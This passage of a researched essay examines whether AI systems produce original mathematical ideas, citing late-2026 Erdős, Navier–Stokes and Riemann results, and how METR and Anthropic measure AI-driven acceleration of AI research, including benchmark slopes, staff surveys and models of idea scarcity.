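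The number solved had risen to 17 of the 68 by 29 October, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the results page kept by Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark. Many of the new solutions came from a large release by OpenAI, which did not work under the benchmark's fixed budget.

### How new one short proof is

Because these problems were open, no model could have copied a complete solution. But Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved with a small change to existing methods, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from repackaged work. Problem 548 is short enough to use as an example.

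In 1962, Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every possible tree with k points. A tree is a connected network without loops.

If nine people form three separate trios of mutual friends, the network has nine friendships as links and no connected group of four. For k = 4, the formula also gives (4 − 2) × 9 / 2 = 9, so the conjecture implies that any ten friendships among nine people must include both possible trees of four: a chain, and one person with three friends.

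Astra's proof puts the people in every possible order and counts the friends of whoever comes first. With m friendships, the average count is 2m/n, which is 20/9 or about 2.2 in this example. The proof then shows by induction that the average cannot exceed k − 2 if some tree with k points is missing. Since 2.2 is more than 2, no tree of four is missing. (The full count also records each friend's position in the order.)

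The proof uses two textbook techniques, induction and counting one quantity in two ways. The choice of what to count is new. One could call this recombination or a new idea, as with Kekulé's ring. The proof was hard to find even though its components were familiar, and mathematicians had settled only special cases in over sixty years. Adamczewski and Bloom call the argument "surprisingly short and elegant".

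Astra also solved some problems in more than one way. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom count three distinct arguments among its four proofs for problem 126 and three among its six for problem 74. Its two proofs for problem 1 are essentially the same. So repeated attempts by one model don't always produce the same idea, despite the homogenisation seen in product ideas and research proposals.

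### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth motion can develop a singularity, a point at which the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer, as one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that AI agents had proved that a singularity can form when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the prize rules allow.

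In words, the equations state that:

outside force = acceleration + momentum carried by the flow + pressure gradient − viscous friction

It is easy to write down a motion that blows up and use this equation to calculate the force it requires, but the force usually blows up too. It is hard to find a motion for which the terms on the right become enormous but cancel so exactly that the force stays smooth.

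Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the strategy to the Spanish researchers Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They built an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, and combined them into a "cascade" that contains a singularity. By 2023 they had done this for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but only with a rough force.

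Adding infinitely many smooth pieces can produce something rough. Suppose each ripple on a surface is half as high as the last and a quarter as wide. The heights add up to at most twice the height of the first ripple, but each ripple is twice as steep as the last, so the steepness has no limit. Similarly, each layer of the cascade needed only a smooth force, but the total force was not smooth.

The missing step was a cascade with a smooth total force. According to Quanta Magazine, both OpenAI's agents and a rival team appear to have built one. The rival team, Tristan Buckmaster at New York University and Levent Alpöge at Anthropic, used several companies' models on related equations. OpenAI's agents therefore borrowed the broad strategy from people and added the control of the force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the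 heroes of the story. In Boden's terms, the agents seem to have explored a style of thinking that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had opened, more than transformed it.

People also chose the problem. OpenAI's staff heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set agents to work on all the open ones. When the agents solved a related question about the Euler equations, staff moved more agents to the Navier–Stokes problem. They asked some groups for a proof and others for a disproof, encouraged varied approaches, and passed useful insights between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started.

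The rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had kept drafts in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's complaint that OpenAI did not answer when he asked whether its model had trained on those Codex sessions. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the work, but at first could not rule out that anonymised usage data had improved its models. *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* (Hindustan Times) reports that OpenAI later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. Even if that is right, the rumour helped OpenAI by suggesting to its staff that such problems could now be solved.

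### What a Lean proof guarantees

Lean relies on a small program called the kernel, which checks that each step of a proof follows from basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another.

The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone formalizing it typed "odd numbers" instead of "primes", the kernel would accept a proof of a trivial statement.

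The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applies four tests to a formal proof:

1. Experts have confirmed that the formal statement expresses the original problem.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
4. Independent checkers accept every step.

On 20 November, after months of work with Claude, Alpöge released a proof concerning the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and it passed all four tests within a day.

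A paper can be wrong even if the code published with it passes these tests. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, which found that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper does not match its Lean code. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Mathematicians who study the paper for its ideas may therefore be reading an argument that Lean never checked.

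The table gives the state of checking in late November 2026.

| Result | Checks so far | Written argument |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI) | Lean proof; the Clay Institute says the problem has "apparently been settled" but is still reviewing it | 166 pages that do not match the Lean code |
| Navier–Stokes without a force (Buckmaster and Alpöge) | Incomplete, because a data file needed for a key step is missing | 79 pages |
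| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, half of another Millennium problem (OpenAI) | Lean proof; five physicists chosen by OpenAI accept that it addresses the right question | 1,147 pages, not public |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude) | Lean proof that passed all four tests | Not public |

OpenAI's largest release came on 6 October, when it published 722 manuscripts from the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counts 706 significant results. Many come with Lean proofs, but The Next Web reported that OpenAI had warned the others could contain errors, so the manuscripts cannot all be counted as confirmed discoveries.

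Specialists doubt whether people can learn much from these proofs more than they doubt whether the proofs are correct. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very hard to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting. Both were commenting two weeks after the release, and a badly written proof may still contain a new idea.

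The Yang–Mills proof seems to have depended more on labour than on a new approach. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten said that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He expects the other half of the problem, for which no such techniques exist, to remain open for a long time. If models solved that half soon, it would be better evidence of originality than this proof.

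The Riemann proof could be even better evidence. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March, before the proof existed, that people prize such problems because a solution probably needs a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Nobody can yet tell whether this proof contains either. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) gives one detail of Claude's part, which is that it suggested how long to make a chain of operations called theta lifts. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he has not fully mastered some of the mathematics involved. But he chose the problem and worked on it throughout, and his account does not show which ideas were Claude's and which were his.

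### Results that somebody already had

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloom objected that GPT-5 had found existing papers with the solutions, and that his website listed the problems as open only because he did not know of those papers. This literature search was useful, since a paper may describe a problem in quite different terms from the website, but it was not a mathematical discovery.

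Later solutions to Erdős problems were new but often modest. Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. They make exceptions for three famous problems, including the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026.

Another dispute followed in August, when OpenAI published solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems. Its announcement originally said that none of them had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A Lean proof cannot reveal such borrowing, because Lean's kernel checks only the logic. Gupta and Pruthi also found uncredited borrowing in AI-generated research proposals. Unlike a proposal that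 copies an old method, which offers nothing new, a proof that borrows one may still settle an open question.

Some earlier work is never published. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

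How much credit Claude deserves is disputed, and depends on what those findings contained. If they already described the system and what it does, Claude helped to analyse or describe a discovery people had made. If they contained only raw observations, Claude may have supplied the step that explained them. Either way, the group provided the problem and years of data.

A search of published papers would not settle the matter, because the closest earlier work was unpublished and held by the group itself. The same difficulty applies to Buckmaster's questions about his Codex drafts. As more scientists give unfinished work to models, outsiders will find it harder to tell where an idea began. A company could help by publishing all the prompts and uploaded files alongside its claim, with the scientists' permission.

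### Failures that nobody announces

A correct proof of an open conjecture is an achievement no matter how many attempts failed. But readers need to know about the failures to work out how often models succeed, how much a success costs and whether newer models do better than older ones.

AI companies rarely publish their systems' failed attempts. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, notes that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each of its ten August results but did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged failures on other major problems without giving a number. If each attempt cost up to $2,000, the average cost per success would be at most $4,000 if OpenAI had tried 20 problems, and at most $200,000 if it had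 tried 1,000.

OpenAI's September figures are more informative. The company's agents produced about 300 billion tokens on all the problems they attempted, of which only about 130 billion went into Navier–Stokes. OpenAI did not describe how the agents failed on the other Millennium problems.

FrontierMath Erdős avoids this bias because Bloom fixed the list before the models started and Epoch AI reported every result. But it tests only problem solving. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering what to prove is often much harder than proving it.

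An AI's success can also depend partly on the choice of question. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, includes a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable proved one of the August results once people had given them the problem. Astra may therefore have come first partly because OpenAI asked it first, though the other models may have benefited from knowing that a proof existed or from seeing the published one.

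### Search against an automatic score

Machines produced unexpected ideas before there were language models. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that commentators at first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo had calculated that a human player would choose it about once in 10,000 times. The move turned out to be strong, and AlphaGo won the game.

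AlphaGo learned from human games and then from playing against itself. During a game, it searched through continuations and estimated which were most likely to lead to a win. The rules of Go determine who has won, so the program could learn from millions of games without a person judging its moves. This allowed it to find a move that people had dismissed.

In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, a language model proposes changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best comparable method, from 1969, needed 49.

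Google DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve to speed up its own AI training. AlphaEvolve made an important piece of code for training Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the code had taken up about a twentieth of the training time, which limited how much speeding it up could save overall (Amdahl's law). AlphaEvolve also sped up another common AI calculation by up to 32.5%, and a scheduling rule it found recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average.

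These are real contributions by AI to AI development, and they benefited the Gemini models that AlphaEvolve ran on. But people chose what to improve, and each improvement was quick to test. A program can time a piece of code in seconds and check that its output is still correct.

Some forecasters now expect faster AI progress because of the mathematical results, but most AI research is harder to check than a proof. A proof stays valid once proof-checking software has accepted it. A company can also have thousands of agents search for faster code, much as OpenAI did for a Navier–Stokes proof. But a training method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so the company has to train a large model to find out.

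## Measured acceleration inside AI companies

Outsiders rarely see the results of AI companies' training experiments, so they can't easily tell whether AI is already speeding up AI research. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, staff of METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied this question at Anthropic with access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports their findings.

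The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They had previously thought a large acceleration was unlikely, because each advance tends to be harder than the last and progress depends on ever more computing power. Most of the team now believe the pace has doubled, but some disagreement remains.

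### From benchmark scores to a rate of progress

METR's main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The rate of progress is the slope of a line through the models' scores plotted against time.

Two models are not enough to draw that line, as scores from Epoch AI's own index show. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024, and an updated version scored 134.3 four months later, a gain of about 12.6 points a year. But the uncertainty range for the second score is 129.9 to 138.7, so even if the first score were exact, the rate could be anywhere from about zero to 26 points a year.

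METR therefore compared the trend across Anthropic's models before October 2025 with the trend since. The later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For example, if the index had risen 10 points a year before October 2025, it would have risen 19 points in the year after.

The ratio depends on the earlier slope as much as on the later one. If the earlier rate in this example were 13.6 points a year, the same 19 points would be an acceleration by a factor of only 1.4. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR offers two explanations for the difference between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would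 make 1.9 an overestimate, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the 1.4 less reliable.

Analyzing the data in other ways gave results from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. This range is more informative than the confidence interval, which is valid only if one particular method is right.

A change in the type of model can also make a trend steeper. Epoch AI found that two separate lines best fit progress since 2023, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline period contains both types, so the baseline may understate how fast Anthropic was already improving its reasoning models by October 2025. In that case, part of the apparent acceleration would come from a change in training methods that people introduced.

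The measured acceleration also depends heavily on models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, the safety document it published with that model, gave an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because METR included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that, from public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace. The internal models make that argument harder to defend, although three models are a small sample.

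The AECI also covers only tasks that a program or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that progress may not have accelerated as much on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Choosing a research problem is one of those tasks. But METR also says that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in practical usefulness, so the index could either overstate or understate progress.

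### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without it would be about 1.2 times the old one. If the true pace is 1.3 times the old one, AI would account for only about 0.24 of the extra 0.3.

The estimate rests partly on ruling out other causes, most obviously spending on chips. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more compute than it did, but that alone doesn't explain why progress sped up. If a company triples its training compute every year and gains five index points each time, compute adds five points a year both before and after October 2025. A faster rise after that date must have another cause.

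This answer covers training compute. A company can also give its researchers more chips for experiments, which would speed up their work even if AI did none of it. Spending on AI agents is different because those agents are part of the AI contribution METR is trying to measure.

METR also considered hiring, new data and research breakthroughs as causes of the acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thought these might have started it, but that they could not explain why it had lasted. That argument is stronger against a single batch of new data than against a breakthrough, since researchers may need a year or more to exploit a new method fully. METR says that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

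An estimate reached by elimination is only as reliable as the list of alternatives considered. Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning on this point, so outsiders cannot recalculate the 80%, and it is best read as the judgement of people who saw the data.

### What staff say about their own productivity

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than the benchmark trend suggests. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That estimate was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

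METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers, and because a person who works faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor (Amdahl's law).

Similar figures had already met with scepticism. wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong, discussed an earlier Anthropic system card in which heavy users of AI reported a median productivity gain of 2x and a mean above 3x. Anthropic later reported a 4x gain for Mythos. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that figure, if taken literally, means AI is as useful as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including thinking and meetings. The post calls this very unlikely.

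Programmers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI allowed or forbidden at random. They believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had made them 19% slower. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it can't show how much current models help.

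Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey of AI users in spring 2026, METR (2026) found that people reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. The two can differ because a researcher might use AI to make thirty charts in the time she used to spend on ten, but need only twelve of them.

Counting code avoids relying on self-reports but has its own problems. Anthropic reported in June that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that this implies each researcher's effective output more than doubled, even though coding is only part of the job, but others at METR disagree.

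A standard economic formula gives a sense of the reasoning. It raises the growth in each input to the power of that input's share in the work:

growth in research output = (growth in code)^(coding's share of research)

If coding makes up half of research, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much research. If coding makes up a third, the result is twice as much research. The calculation assumes, as Kwa does, that a line of code is worth as much as before. That assumption fails if models write longer programs for the same job, or if people write programs they don't need because code is easier to produce.

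AI progress depends on compute as well as researchers' output, so even a correct figure for their output would not show how fast AI is progressing. Anthropic states in its safety policy that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the pace of progress.

### Anthropic's changing position

That policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic meets it if a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of improvement doubles, so that one year brings two years of progress at the baseline pace.

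AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic compares the new pace with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without significant help from AI, which is stricter than METR's comparison with a whole earlier period. If progress had averaged 10 index points a year but reached 12 in its best long stretch, a later rate of 19 would be 1.9 times the average but only about 1.6 times the best.

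Anthropic's position changed quickly in the second half of 2026. In August, its public risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version was less definite. In September, Anthropic had still found no sustained doubling.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Acceleration of less than 2 | Zinner |
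| August | Private version of the report | Central estimate just below 2, but more than 2 is "plausible" | Brinsa |
| September | Opus 5.5 system card | Acceleration of at least 1.5 | Zvi |
| By early November | Haiku 5.5 system card | Acceleration of 1.7 | Infobae |
| 2 November | Amended share-offering document | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold | Zinner |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model does not meet the threshold, but the assessment is uncertain | Zinner |
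| 10 November | Second amendment to the share-offering document | Anthropic has met the threshold | Zinner |

The last two entries are compatible, because the system card concerns one model and the share-offering document concerns the company's research as a whole. Anthropic also based its decision on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this. Benchmark scores come after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear trend may act too late. But the announcement adds little to METR's estimate as evidence of acceleration that has already happened. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them.

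In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the August report that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thinks a public statement of "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". However, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

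This was METR's second criticism of Anthropic's reporting in a year. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could fully automate it.

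Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded to the November findings by saying that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. On 30 November, its chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, since only Anthropic knew the original schedule.

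### The redacted evidence

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on missing material, but it accepts that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

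McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking whether the missing evidence supports METR's reading. METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Critics want someone else to see the full report, and Zvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena it.

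There are some reasons to trust METR's account. Its staff changed their minds after seeing the data, in a direction they had thought unlikely. They also reported their disagreements and gave a wide range. But they depended on Anthropic for the data, and the two employees they worked with most closely were the company's specialists in measuring acceleration. A second team with the same access might have chosen a different baseline.

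A separate arrangement may make later work easier to check. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space and internal access in October. They can publish assessments of risks and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data and certain details of model design.

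### Assistance, autonomy and ideas

Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part, but in McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Amodei wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet build its own successor, though it might be able to "in the near future".

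Anthropic's index of AI involvement in its research shows a similar pattern, with the share of work that Claude "leads" rising from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Ramez Naam, a technologist who doubts that self-improvement will run away, points out that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of tasks in Anthropic's chart but completed none autonomously. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which is a reason for caution about both the level and the trend. A newer model may be more willing than an older one to describe Claude as leading.

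The term "leading" also doesn't specify who thought of the task. If a researcher asks Claude to find out why a training run keeps crashing, Claude may plan and carry out the whole investigation. That takes some experimental taste, but the researcher chose the problem.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The system works under human direction, and people still set the company's research priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

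Naam finds OpenAI's data much less impressive than the announcement. On internal research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July's results were close to the average for the period. On METR's coding tasks, Mythos Preview had the same 80% success rate on tasks of three hours.

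Naam acknowledges that part of that gap comes from differences between the tasks. Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer, while a real research request may leave out much of the information the model needs. The lack of progress by July is weaker evidence, because researchers may give better models harder tasks of the same length, which would keep the success rate flat. The data also end before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

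OpenAI's figures and METR's estimate can both be right, because they measure different things at different companies. Suppose a task would take a researcher eight hours, and a model does it in one hour but needs an hour of her help. The model saves her seven hours, even though it didn't complete the task alone. If many tasks are like this, research can speed up a good deal while the length of task that models complete alone hardly changes.

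Anthropic's pace could double without AI supplying any original ideas. None of METR's main published findings separates ideas and judgement from implementation, and faster coding could produce the same rise in benchmark scores. But METR also received internal records of which staff were credited with progress. If those records show that most advances still come from the same few researchers as before, AI is probably multiplying the output of people who still have the ideas. If the advances come from many more people, or from proposals first made by a model, AI may be making good ideas less scarce.

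## Whether faster AI research needs original ideas

Anthropic's research may have doubled in pace while people still supplied most of the ideas. It is less clear how far research can speed up this way before a shortage of ideas holds it back. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 455*, a May issue of his newsletter, that AI systems were about to start building themselves. He put the chance that a leading model could train its own successor without human help at about 60% by the end of 2028, but only 30% for 2027. He gave the lower figure because he thinks AI research needs some creativity and "heterodox insights", which AI had not yet shown in a major way.

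The argument that an explosion needs original ideas from AI has three premises:

1. Progress in AI depends partly on original ideas.
2. AI systems cannot yet supply those ideas.
3. Doing everything else faster cannot make up for the lack of them.

Clark accepts the first two but only part of the third. He thinks even uncreative systems could push AI forward, though more slowly than creative ones.

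### Large ideas and small refinements

In Clark's account, most progress comes from a routine. Researchers take a system that works, make part of it larger, fix what breaks and scale up again. They only occasionally have an idea like the transformer, the network design behind most current language models.

Many small refinements can produce a large gain because their effects multiply. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball cites Dario Amodei's estimate that human-led research makes a single company's models about four times as efficient each year. Seventy improvements of 2% each would be enough for that, since 1.02^70 is about 4.

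Researchers disagree about how much of the past gain in training efficiency came from the transformer. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) puts its share at about 20%, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts it at 72%. Both calculate the share with logarithms because the gains multiply. If all improvements together made training 20,000 times as efficient and the transformer accounts for a factor of 7, its share is log 7 / log 20,000, or about 20%.

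| Gain in training efficiency | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* |
|---|---|---|
| All improvements | about 20,000-fold | about 3,360-fold |
| Transformer | 7-fold | 352-fold |
| Everything else | about 2,900-fold | about 10-fold |

The last row is the total divided by the transformer's factor. On the 2024 estimate, refinements would have changed the field greatly even without the transformer, while on the 2025 estimate they would have achieved little by comparison.

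The 2025 estimate is much higher because it assumes that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grows with the amount of computing. At a small scale, all the improvements tested combined for only about a 7.9-fold gain. The 352-fold figure comes from extending the trend to 2023 computing budgets, so it could be far off if the trend changes.

Neither estimate settles whether AI must have such ideas itself. The field has been refining and enlarging one major design for years, and AI could speed up that work without replacing the design. A company can also buy more chips without having a new idea, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* concludes that growth in computing power has probably contributed more to recent progress than better algorithms have.

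### Shallow and deep changes

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, gives a more detailed record. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026), both of METR, use the speedrun to distinguish deep changes from shallow ones. Deep changes need theoretical insight, a new design or an idea from a distant field, while shallow ones are changes such as adjusting a setting. The table gives some of their examples.

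| Change | Depth | Improvement in training time |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, a new rule for updating a model's parameters | Deep | 21% |
| Skip connections borrowed from a 2015 image-processing network | Deep | 8% |
| Switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software library | Shallow | 30% |
| Upgrading PyTorch, the standard training software | Shallow | 8% |
| Replacing slow loops with faster library calls (AI agent) | Shallow | about 1.2% |
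| Merging two chip operations into one (AI agent) | Shallow | about 0.9% |

A shallow change can save more time than a deep one. METR (2026) classified all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Shallow and moderate changes together account for a factor of about 21, and deeper ideas account for the remaining factor of about 1.5, since the factors multiply.

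Many of the shallow changes imported other people's original work, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that original ideas matter little. Switching to FlexAttention was easy only because other engineers had built a sophisticated library. Of the first 20 records, only one, Muon, introduced an idea that began in the competition. Among later records the share was 33%, presumably because contestants had already used much of what they could borrow. A company at the frontier has fewer outside ideas to import than a hobbyist catching up with it.

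The competition may also undervalue deep ideas because it tests them on a model with only 124 million parameters. Muon later helped train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, but a setting tuned for the small model may be useless at that size.

Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and METR rated none of the four as deep. Four records are too few to show that AI differs from people in supplying deep ideas. A contestant who invented something in a third of her records would still go four records without an invention about 20% of the time. One agent found a bug that people had missed for months, which was useful but not original.

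The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got a similar result in a larger experiment. Over about two days, his agent tried roughly 700 changes to a small model's training and found about 20 that helped, cutting the time to reach a target by about 11%. Karpathy had not found these changes himself, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research. METR (2026) regards public examples like these as biased towards successes and hard to compare with human effort.

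The mathematical results of late 2026 weaken the premise that AI cannot supply original ideas. Clark had much less evidence of AI originality in May. A team had used a Gemini model on about 700 Erdős problems and got 13 solutions, one of which the team considered mildly interesting. Clark also thought it a slightly bad sign that, ten years after AlphaGo's Move 37, no more impressive example of machine insight had replaced it as the standard one.

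### When the easy improvements run out

Cunningham and Shetty compare research to picking apples. People can reach the whole tree but pick slowly, while agents pick quickly but can reach only the lower branches. The share of apples left on the tree is:

share left = λ × e^(−H − A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−H)

Here λ is the share of apples that agents can reach, and H and A are human and agent effort, each weighted by how fast that kind of worker finds apples. If λ is 60%, two units of agent effort leave 48% of the apples on the tree and four units leave 41%, but no amount of agent effort alone leaves less than 40%. Adding one unit of human effort to the four units of agent effort leaves 15%.

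This is why, in the model, running an agent twice does not give twice the progress. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that agents in March 2026 could add the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work to a well-studied problem. Each new generation of models can get further and brings a jump in progress, after which the company gets better value from people again. Frequent releases would make these jumps look like a smooth trend.

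In AI research, the improvements that agents find also help the next generation of agents find harder ones. Suppose one generation can find improvements 10 units harder than the previous generation could, and those improvements let the next generation go 8 units further. If each gain remains 80% of the one before, the following gains are 6.4, 5.1 and so on, and the total never exceeds 50. If the second gain is 12 instead and that ratio holds, each gain is larger than the last and the process continues without human help.

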